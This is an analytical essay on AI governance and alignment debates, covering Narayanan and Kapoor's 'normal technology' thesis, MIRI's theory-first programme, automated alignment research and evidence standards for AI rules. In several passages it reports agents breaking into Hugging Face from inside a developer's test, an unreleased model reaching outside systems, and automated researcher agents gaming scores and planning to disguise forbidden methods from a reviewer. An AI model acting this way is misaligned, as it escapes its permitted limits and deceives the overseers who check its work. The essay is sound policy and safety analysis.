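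Other proposals would limit who may have powerful models, through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or bans on publishing model weights. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the hardware keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce such limits. They also argue that a few companies would dominate the market, and a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

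The table includes these proposals and Narayanan and Kapoor's own programme of "resilience", which prepares society to cope with harm from AI whatever form it takes.

| Proposal | What has to be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gates to AGI | There is a serious chance that such systems would replace people for good, and governments can enforce a limit | People lose the benefits while the limit lasts, or secret projects take the lead |
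| Pace the frontier | AI is speeding up its own development, and extra time makes it safer | Benefits arrive later and the risk stays much the same |
| Develop tools for pacing | People may need to slow AI research, and the tools take time to build | Governments pay for tools they never need, and might misuse them |
| Limit who has powerful models | Few groups can build them, and governments can keep it that way | Power is concentrated, and attackers get the models anyway |
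| Resilience: research, incident reports, stronger defences | Harms will occur that nobody has predicted | Some money and effort are wasted |
| Resilience: open models and more competition | People can control advanced AI by ordinary means | Dangerous models are public and nobody can recall them |

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI as a tool that people can control, to predict that AI will change the economy over decades, and to recommend that people keep treating it as a tool, without drastic new policies.

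The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. After a company releases a model, others have to build products with it, and then people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

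The recommendation depends more on Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people would lose control only if capable systems also gained power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that capable systems will gain power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping power from the systems, using methods such as audits, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task.

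Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong, so they consider how policies would work under different views of AI. Some policies help on any view, such as funding research on risks and building early warning systems. Others help on one view and do harm on another. Limiting access to models might contain a superintelligence, but if AI is an ordinary technology, it mainly strengthens a few companies. Encouraging open models helps if AI is an ordinary technology but might do harm if superintelligence is a real threat. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise between such conflicting policies works. They recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition for now, while being ready to change course.

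That last piece of advice is weaker than the rest because nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights. Anyone who values the ability to correct mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should be more reluctant to release the most capable models than to fund another research programme.

They object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and this objection doesn't depend on what AI is like. It applies to requiring a licence to develop a model, but not to paying for better defences. They note that scholars as well as companies opposed a California AI safety bill, and they think many of the scholars did so because the arguments for it persuaded only people who already shared its assumptions.

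This is a value premise, and a person could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI and still reject it. It is also hard to apply, because someone must decide which beliefs reasonable people can reject. In July more than 1,000 people who work at the companies said there was a real risk that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. Others don't have to agree with them, but their statement makes it harder to treat the belief as peculiar to one camp.

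### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who had raised fears about grey goo, made a similar mixture of claims about AI in 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own long-term goals. He expected developers to automate research step by step, producing a growing collection of services that each did a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit, or building new services. Together, he argued, these services could do anything an AGI could do, without any of them seeking control of the world.

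Drexler described how AI development works and forecast where it would lead. He also advised developers to keep tasks bounded, with limited time and resources, so that people could check the results.

Drexler's advice could be right even if his forecast was wrong. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that tools would tend to become agents, because a system that acts for itself is worth more to its owner than one that waits for instructions. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents, which fits Branwen's expectation better than Drexler's. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a system given a narrow task may not act narrowly, since ExploitGym was a bounded test with a score at the end. Drexler could reply that he warned developers not to build hundreds of agents with hacking tools and a shared message board. That is a good defence of his advice, but he would be conceding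 that developers had reasons not to follow it.

### How "normal technology" fared in 2026

Many critics of Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the word "normal". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that automation on the scale they expect would be highly abnormal. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicts that the phrase "normal technology" will invite misreading. The reviewer also notes that their argument is not a reason to oppose laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world.

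The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a better objection. It argues that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", and from there to "AI is normal". Impacts might well be gradual at first and not later. Yet the essay says the paper's policy conclusions may be correct, for reasons that have more to do with AI being abnormal, such as the need to strengthen defences as fast as attackers improve. If people who describe AI in opposite ways can support the same policy, its value can't depend entirely on which description is true.

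The events of 2026 bear most on three of their claims. They wrote that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, meaning use in the world, and not from development, but the agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a developer's test. They argued that nobody would give a system important work before it had proved reliable on less important work. That may be true, but it doesn't protect against a system that is still being tested. They also expected agents trained to maximise a single score to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings, but in July some agents preoccupied with a score managed to break into another company.

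Other parts of their account did better. If the outside researchers were right that the attack was crude and stoppable, ordinary computer security is a good defence, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain. Thickstun made the related point that defenders can use the same ability to find flaws as attackers. One break-in hardly affects the prediction of slow economic change, which will take years to test.

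Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they thought human performance was already close to the limit. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI had beaten debate champions and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations are weak evidence about persuading someone to do something dangerous, because people often give to charity willingly. But their idea that trained people are near the limit now looks doubtful.

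Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement seems to have shifted. In 2025 O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual slow pattern. In July 2026, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his comment on Anthropic's chart he went further, writing that a fully closed loop of AI building AI could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He called this loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power.

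Narayanan and Amodei disagree about how close such a loop is, but both now think it could threaten human control and that rules should deal with it. This agreement may be the most useful development in the dispute. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent the loop. Such a rule doesn't need a definition of AGI, but it does need a standard for how much human involvement keeps a loop from being closed, and officials would have to verify that involvement inside the companies.

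### Is it too early for a policy on superintelligence?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that policy for superintelligence is premature. There are good reasons to agree. A law must define what it covers, and definitions of superintelligence are even vaguer than those of AGI. Laws based on a false picture of the technology may also be hard to repeal, and politicians who use up their credibility on a distant danger may have less left when a nearer one appears. A writer at Lawfare argues that the definitions of AI in current bills may not fit the models of a few years from now. Amodei himself admits that nobody fully understands the technology, and the writer thinks legislators should share his humility. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to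 try to predict electricity.

Some recent proposals show the danger of too much detail. In one, "Plan A" from *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the scenario has economic output growing by 50 percent in 2032 and employment falling to 12 percent. The newsletter's author finds these figures so absurd that he is inclined to dismiss the whole scenario. That goes too far, since a treaty might be a good idea even if the growth figures are wildly wrong. But attaching such figures to a treaty gives readers a reason to reject it that has little to do with the treaty itself.

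The reply to Leicht is that some preparation has to begin before superintelligence arrives. The EU took three years to pass its AI Act, and the signatories of the July letter think AI research might speed up in less time than that. If they are right, a government that waits for a clear description of superintelligence will have no inspectors, no agreement with China and no way to check compliance when it gets that description. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with less time between knowing too little about a technology and being too late to change it.

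I think the reply works for institutions but not for detailed rules. A government can train inspectors and negotiate channels for reporting accidents without knowing what a superintelligence would be like, because those tasks mostly require knowledge of companies and other governments. But it can't sensibly decide what software a superintelligence must contain.

### Which proposals go too far

The charge that proposals for AGI go further than what is known is strongest against requirements like the Millennium Project's, which specify the parts of a system before anyone knows its design. It also applies to proposals that depend on a confident forecast, either that people will almost inevitably be replaced or that AI will remain controllable by ordinary means. Promoting open models depends on such a forecast as much as closing the gates does, although critics of AGI proposals seldom say so.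 Closing the gates can at least be defended with only a moderate probability of disaster. Its supporters still have to show that governments could enforce the limits, and there is little evidence for that so far.

Some parts of Amodei's plan need more justification than others. Embedded evaluators would be worth having even if he is wrong about the speed of progress, because they would help find out whether he is. Limits on the rate of progress need much more justification, including some reason to believe that researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer.

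The charge of going beyond what is known about AGI largely doesn't apply to the employees' letter, or to the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme that would help whichever view of AGI is right. Supporters of these proposals can admit they don't know what AGI is or when it will come, because that ignorance is part of their case for building tools and defences now. They still need evidence that those measures would work. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and did not act on them in time, so collecting warnings is not enough unless somebody has the job of responding.

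## Must alignment methods wait for a theory of what is being aligned?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing what OpenAI wanted. Alignment researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Most work by trial and error. They train a model, look for bad behaviour, change the training and look again. Some researchers, many of them at MIRI, have long argued that trial and error will fail for very capable systems unless people first understand much better how such systems reason.

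### A Moon flight without Newton

In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, imagined people who had learned to fly before they had calculus or a theory of how moons and planets move. With enough money and persistence they might get a rocket into space, but they couldn't land it on the Moon, because the route is curved and they would have no way to calculate it.

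Soares compared alignment to knowing how to steer a rocket towards any chosen place. He distinguished this from preventing an explosion, which is the job of safety engineers, and from choosing where on the Moon to land, which other people do.

He suggested starting with a much simpler question. How would someone have to fire a cannonball to make it circle a perfectly round Earth with no air? Nobody wants to send people to the Moon by cannon, but anyone who can't answer this is not ready to plan the trip. With Newton's mechanics the answer takes one line. A ball fired horizontally at ground level stays in orbit if its speed is

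*v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius. At that speed the ball falls exactly as fast as the ground curves away beneath it.

MIRI's own cannonball problems were about reasoning. Standard theories of rational choice assume that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. A chess program contains all the rules of chess, and those rules determine whether White can always force a win, but the program can't work out the answer. In 2016 MIRI researchers published "logical induction", a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Soares thought that without such a method, the best theories of rational agents did not describe any machine that people could build. He did not expect the lack of one to make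 an AI system cause a disaster.

In 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One character wants to point a spaceplane at the Moon and let the pilot correct the course on the way. The other, a rocket researcher, replies that steering fins may stop working high up because they push against air. She says a pilot who is nearly on course could still make small corrections, but one who is badly off course could not turn back. She estimates that a plan has roughly no chance of success if it merely seems as if it might work, and perhaps an 85 percent chance in good conditions if it is thoroughly understood.

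The comparison explains what MIRI believed but gives little reason to believe it. Yudkowsky chose a problem that we know people needed a theory to solve. He could have chosen brewing or metalworking, which people learned to do without one. Even in the real Moon race, engineers needed the chance to fail and try again, as well as a theory. In January 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres because an engine burn was mistimed, although its designers knew Newton's laws. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September.

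### Deconfusion

Later in 2018, MIRI named its aim "deconfusion" in a strategy update written mostly in Soares's voice. The word means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. Eight plus infinity seems to equal infinity, so if we subtract infinity from both sides, eight seems to equal zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no clear account of what goes wrong here, but a student today can learn one from the work of Georg Cantor and others. Soares thought that people, himself included, were similarly confused about what it means to "aim" an AI system at a goal.

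Put together, these texts give an argument roughly like this:

1. Developers can produce very capable AI by training it, without a theory of what they are making. Evolution produced human intelligence with no theory at all.
2. Training a system towards a target does not ensure that it will adopt that target. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, and people invented birth control.
3. Unless someone understands why a method works on weaker systems, its success there is little reason to trust it on much stronger ones.
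4. If a powerful enough system has the wrong goal, people will not be able to correct it afterwards.
5. So people must understand how to align such systems before anyone builds one.

Without the premise about correction, the argument describes much ordinary engineering. People built steam boilers that they didn't fully understand, and after some exploded, they built better ones. In the pesticide example, the premise means that L is close to 1 and the total harm is enormous.

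The premise that a failure could be beyond correction is also the hardest to test, because nobody could produce such a failure in an experiment and then publish the results. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but people stopped it, so it is not an example of such a failure.

Progress in deconfusion is also hard to judge. In the 2018 update, Soares conceded that readers would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. MIRI had also decided to keep its new research private by default, partly because it feared that insights into AI might help others build dangerous systems sooner.

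### Learning from artificial toddlers

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already argued for the opposite order in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The Singularity Institute was MIRI's earlier name, and Goertzel had once been its director of research. The "Scary Idea" was the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out the human race.

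Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself. He agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but doubted most of them. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and survived. He also thought a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control, was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

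He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the machine, and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to put it in a theorem. This objection is weaker against MIRI's later position. Yudkowsky's rocket researcher agrees that no theorem can guarantee a landing, and asks only for a plan specific enough for others to find its mistakes.

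Goertzel's alternative was to:

- build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and helpers for scientists;
- study how they think and behave, including their ethics;
- develop a theory from the results;
- decide together what to do next, which might be to go ahead, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that watches over humanity.

Holst and Frølich made progress on scurvy with guinea pigs in a similar way. This approach works if early systems fail in small ways that resemble later systems' failures, and if progress is slow enough for people to learn from the early failures. Goertzel expected both, but MIRI expected some of the worst failures to appear only when it was too late.

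Companies have since built early systems and researchers have studied them closely, but no solid theory has followed, and the companies have kept building more capable systems. Goertzel's plan has no rule for this situation. It is also hard to see how humanity would choose to pause at the end, since he wrote in the same essay that people would not halt technological progress voluntarily.

### Four uses for a theory

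In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts about MIRI's theoretical programme. He agreed with MIRI that people might be unable to intervene once some systems became capable enough, and that they should worry a great deal about an advanced AI unless they understood its workings well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide that understanding. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system.

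Dewey gave the programme about a 10 percent chance of being very helpful, partly because he thought researchers could make more progress by training systems to reason in ways people approve of. He still wanted somebody to fund it, since few others were doing such work. If the lack of a theory was dangerous, he thought researchers would probably learn this early from some milder failure, though he admitted that certain failures might appear only in very capable systems.

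Soares replied that a serious design flaw would lead to catastrophe less often than to a system that did not work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time. This makes the premise about correction less dramatic, because the danger comes from developers who see the problem and go ahead anyway. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. That decision is a good example of lock-in, but people have lived with it for about fifty years.

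Part of the difficulty was that supporters and critics had different ideas of what the theory was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four possibilities:

| Argument | What the theory would provide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, though alignment may be possible without them | The insights may also speed up dangerous AI |
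| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even if they never become exact | Loose concepts may be too remote from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to design at least one safe system | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the resulting design too slow to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict any system, however people made it | The same objections apply, and the task is harder |

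The difference between the last two matters if companies go on training neural networks. A recipe for a safe machine of another kind would then help only if people could be persuaded to switch to it, whereas a theory that can make predictions about any system would apply to the networks they already have. But Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who claimed to be working towards such a theory, although some critics seemed to assume that this was the goal.

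Of the four arguments, only incidental utility leaves open whether alignment needs the theory. Supporters of the other three hold that there is no hope of aligning very capable AI without this research. Rice and Manheim point out that these supporters therefore need to show that other approaches, including work on today's trained models, will not be enough. So evidence that trial and error works counts against the theory-first position, even if that evidence has nothing to do with logic or rational choice.

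### When the theory does not arrive

In 2018 MIRI thought it "very possible" that researchers could clear up enough confusion in time. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that its new research was going too slowly and began to wind much of it down. Yudkowsky and Soares came to think their past efforts had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough for them to pursue. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until human understanding had changed drastically. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

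Their change of strategy follows from the earlier argument if one adds a forecast:

1. Nobody should build such systems before people understand how to align them.
2. Companies will be able to build them before people have that understanding.
3. So governments should stop the companies.

MIRI treats ignorance as the main reason for a rule, whereas people who say "you cannot regulate what you do not understand" treat it as a reason to hold back from making rules. Like the other proposals to halt or pace AI, MIRI's rule still depends on descriptive knowledge, but much of that knowledge is about chip factories, data centres and governments.

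The forecast is open to doubt because MIRI was a small organisation that tried a few approaches, so its failure is only weak evidence that nobody else will succeed. Someone who thinks mistakes can be corrected could also draw the opposite lesson from that failure, that people should stop waiting for a theory and rely on experiments. Which conclusion is right depends on whether mistakes can be corrected, and MIRI's failure is not evidence either way on that question.

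MIRI would also have to say how much understanding is enough to end the halt. In a 2015 footnote, Soares wrote that nobody would suspend a space programme to wait for a perfect theory of gravity. As a first target for alignment, he proposed knowing how to program an immensely powerful computer to reliably pursue some simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. That is more definite than a "drastic" change in understanding, though officials could hardly check it. A permanent halt would also be unacceptable by Soares's standards. He wrote in 2018 that it would be a tragedy comparable to extinction if humanity never built AGI.

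### An experiment with ten failures

The best recent evidence for trial and error comes from a study in which AI did most of the experimenting. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced each of the ten failures they were assigned. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a cleverly worded request gets a model to do something harmful.

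For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a second AI system checked their code before each run.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. If a model starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 of a possible 0.4, or 75 percent. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. They also rejected any method that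 clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For every failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not carry over in this way, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

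For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 percent.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. In a more informative comparison, new groups of agents started from a human idea and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests the agents' advantage came largely from being able to try so many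 things.

None of this required a theory of what deception is inside a neural network, but the agents did rely on earlier discoveries. Nearly all their methods for sycophancy built on one published approach, and their methods for jailbreaks included editing an internal feature that other researchers had found to control whether a model refuses a request. That finding is a small piece of knowledge about how models work. Its use here fits the middle position in *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, that it is reasonable to work on theoretical problems, engineering problems and questions about neural networks at the same time.

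The agents also needed people to have described each failure well enough to measure it. A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately. A good measure of success can take the place of an explanation, as with the tests for vitamin C. But nobody can measure a failure that nobody has thought of, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main problems for their approach.

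### Beyond the tested range

Chen and colleagues' improvements would probably not have impressed MIRI. In 2018 it declined to work on improving the measured reliability of existing systems because it thought an AGI made in a similar way would still be too opaque to align. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through long further training on other tasks, and they accept that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

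Their most ambitious experiment used a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that supplied the final score. In earlier work, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they also did better than people. This is closer to the problem of supervising a system more capable than oneself. But researchers can compare methods only if they can check the strong model's answers, and they may not be able to do that when the system knows more than they do.

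An engineer who tests a rocket's steering fins at altitudes of two and nine kilometres will find that they work at both, but they won't work at 100 kilometres, where there is almost no air for them to push against. Testing a method on a model 4.7 times larger might be like going from two kilometres to nine, in which case the method could still fail on much larger models.

But an engineer who measured the force on the fins, and not just whether they worked, would see it weaken as the rocket climbed. Researchers can look for similar trends by applying one method to increasingly large models. This would warn them if alignment methods lose their effect gradually, but not if a capable model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, since its scores might then keep improving. Chen and colleagues partly allowed for this in their largest experiments by rejecting methods that made the model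 more likely to notice it was being tested.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In a few cases, an agent planned to disguise a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the caught attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable automated researcher might try harder, and people would then have to align it before relying on its work.

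### Making the case before training

Developers can also be asked for an argument about one system instead of a general theory. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

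In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a frontier training run, rather than waiting until deployment. The month before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run and tightened its network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. It started the run ten days after announcing the pause.

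A safety case for such a run might, for example, rest on these claims:

- The model cannot reach the internet during training.
- If it does, staff will notice and stop the run within minutes.
- It will not be capable of serious harm in that time.

The first two claims are mostly about networks and staff. Engineers can test them without a theory of how the model thinks, though OpenAI's safeguards failed on both in the Hugging Face attack. The claim about capability is harder to support because the model does not exist yet. A developer can test a finished system before deploying it, but before training one, the developer has to extrapolate from earlier models or use a theory that predicts what training will produce.

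The proposal therefore demands less than MIRI's position, since a developer would need to understand only enough to justify the next run, but more than ordinary trial and error, in which the developer trains the model and then finds out how it behaves. But the developer's written argument may still be unsound. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe. The developer of a more capable AI model could make the same mistake by citing the good behaviour of earlier models without explaining why the new one should behave the same way.

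## How much evidence should a rule on AI require?

Two years before OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required something similar. Developers of the largest AI models would have had to write a safety plan before they began training and send it to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and people have argued ever since about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it regulates AI.

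### The veto of SB 1047

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to singling out models by how much money and computing power went into them. He thought smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and a law that overlooked them could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored how a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

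Newsom added that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the lack of an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Requiring such an analysis is less demanding than requiring evidence of past harm. Newsom's own warning about small, dangerous models was also a forecast, and he offered no evidence for it.

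In a press release from the California State Senate, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and that nobody can enforce the voluntary promises companies make instead.

Other critics set a higher standard. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress had told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in such calls and said many of them implied that, because nobody has shown that AI could cause a catastrophe, policy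 should not address catastrophic risks until people learn more.

The 17 researchers did not define "highly committal". If they meant rules that are expensive or hard to reverse, their position is close to Bradford Hill's view that some measures need more evidence than others. Asking for more evidence before doing something that cannot be undone is sensible. But the same reasoning applies to inaction when the resulting harm would be permanent, and the researchers set a standard only for acting.

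### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and doesn't recommend a way out of the dilemma.

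It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the rule can become entrenched as well as the technology. Bengio and colleagues also explain why the evidence is slow to appear, and several of the causes they give will not go away with time. For example, some tests miss the harm. When researchers trained language models to sound warm, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, yet the models scored about as well as others on standard benchmarks. Independent researchers also can't afford to repeat the main experiments. The cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if this continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

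Developers know things they don't publish, including what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. They may therefore already know much of what governments want to know about AI, and governments won't get a company's unpublished test results by waiting.

### Is the available evidence biased?

In Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, this lack of disclosure becomes part of an argument against setting the standard of evidence too high. They begin with reasons to think that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture:

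- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 people found that Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some effects are hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still express subtler prejudice in the words it associates with them.
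- Some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986.

*Challenger* is a more complicated example than they suggest. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had seen damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and argued against the launch the night before. So there was evidence of danger, but a count of successful flights did not reveal it. This is a good reason to look beyond the accident record, but not to do without evidence.

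Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of who produces the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that it did not list. A later note disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

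They then ask readers to guess whether each of several calls for more evidence came from the debate over tobacco, fossil fuels or AI. The calls are hard to tell apart, and tobacco companies certainly used theirs to delay regulation. But someone with honest doubts would use much the same words, so the resemblance doesn't show that the doubts about AI are mistaken. Bias can also lead a company to overstate danger rather than conceal it. To impress customers, it may exaggerate what its model can do, as some critics accused OpenAI of doing after the Hugging Face attack.

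### Who gives evidence to regulators?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested a related suspicion, that companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final version. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing duplicates, comments under two pages long and some others, they had 2,664. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

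Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About 42 percent of all research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

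Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of 779 commenters made 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

Tran and colleagues see a conflict between these results and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That may be unfair to some companies, because a count of citations is a rough measure of evidence. A developer that describes the results of its own tests without citing anything may tell an agency more than a professor who cites 20 articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited many laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any of these citations changed an agency's mind.

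### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, and a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. For process rules they draw the opposite conclusion, in steps that amount to this:

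1. Good rules on AI require evidence about its risks.
2. Developers hold much of this evidence, and unless the law requires it, they have reasons not to write it down or publish it.
3. So governments that simply wait will not get enough of it.
4. Process rules would give them more, at little cost.
5. So a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules now.

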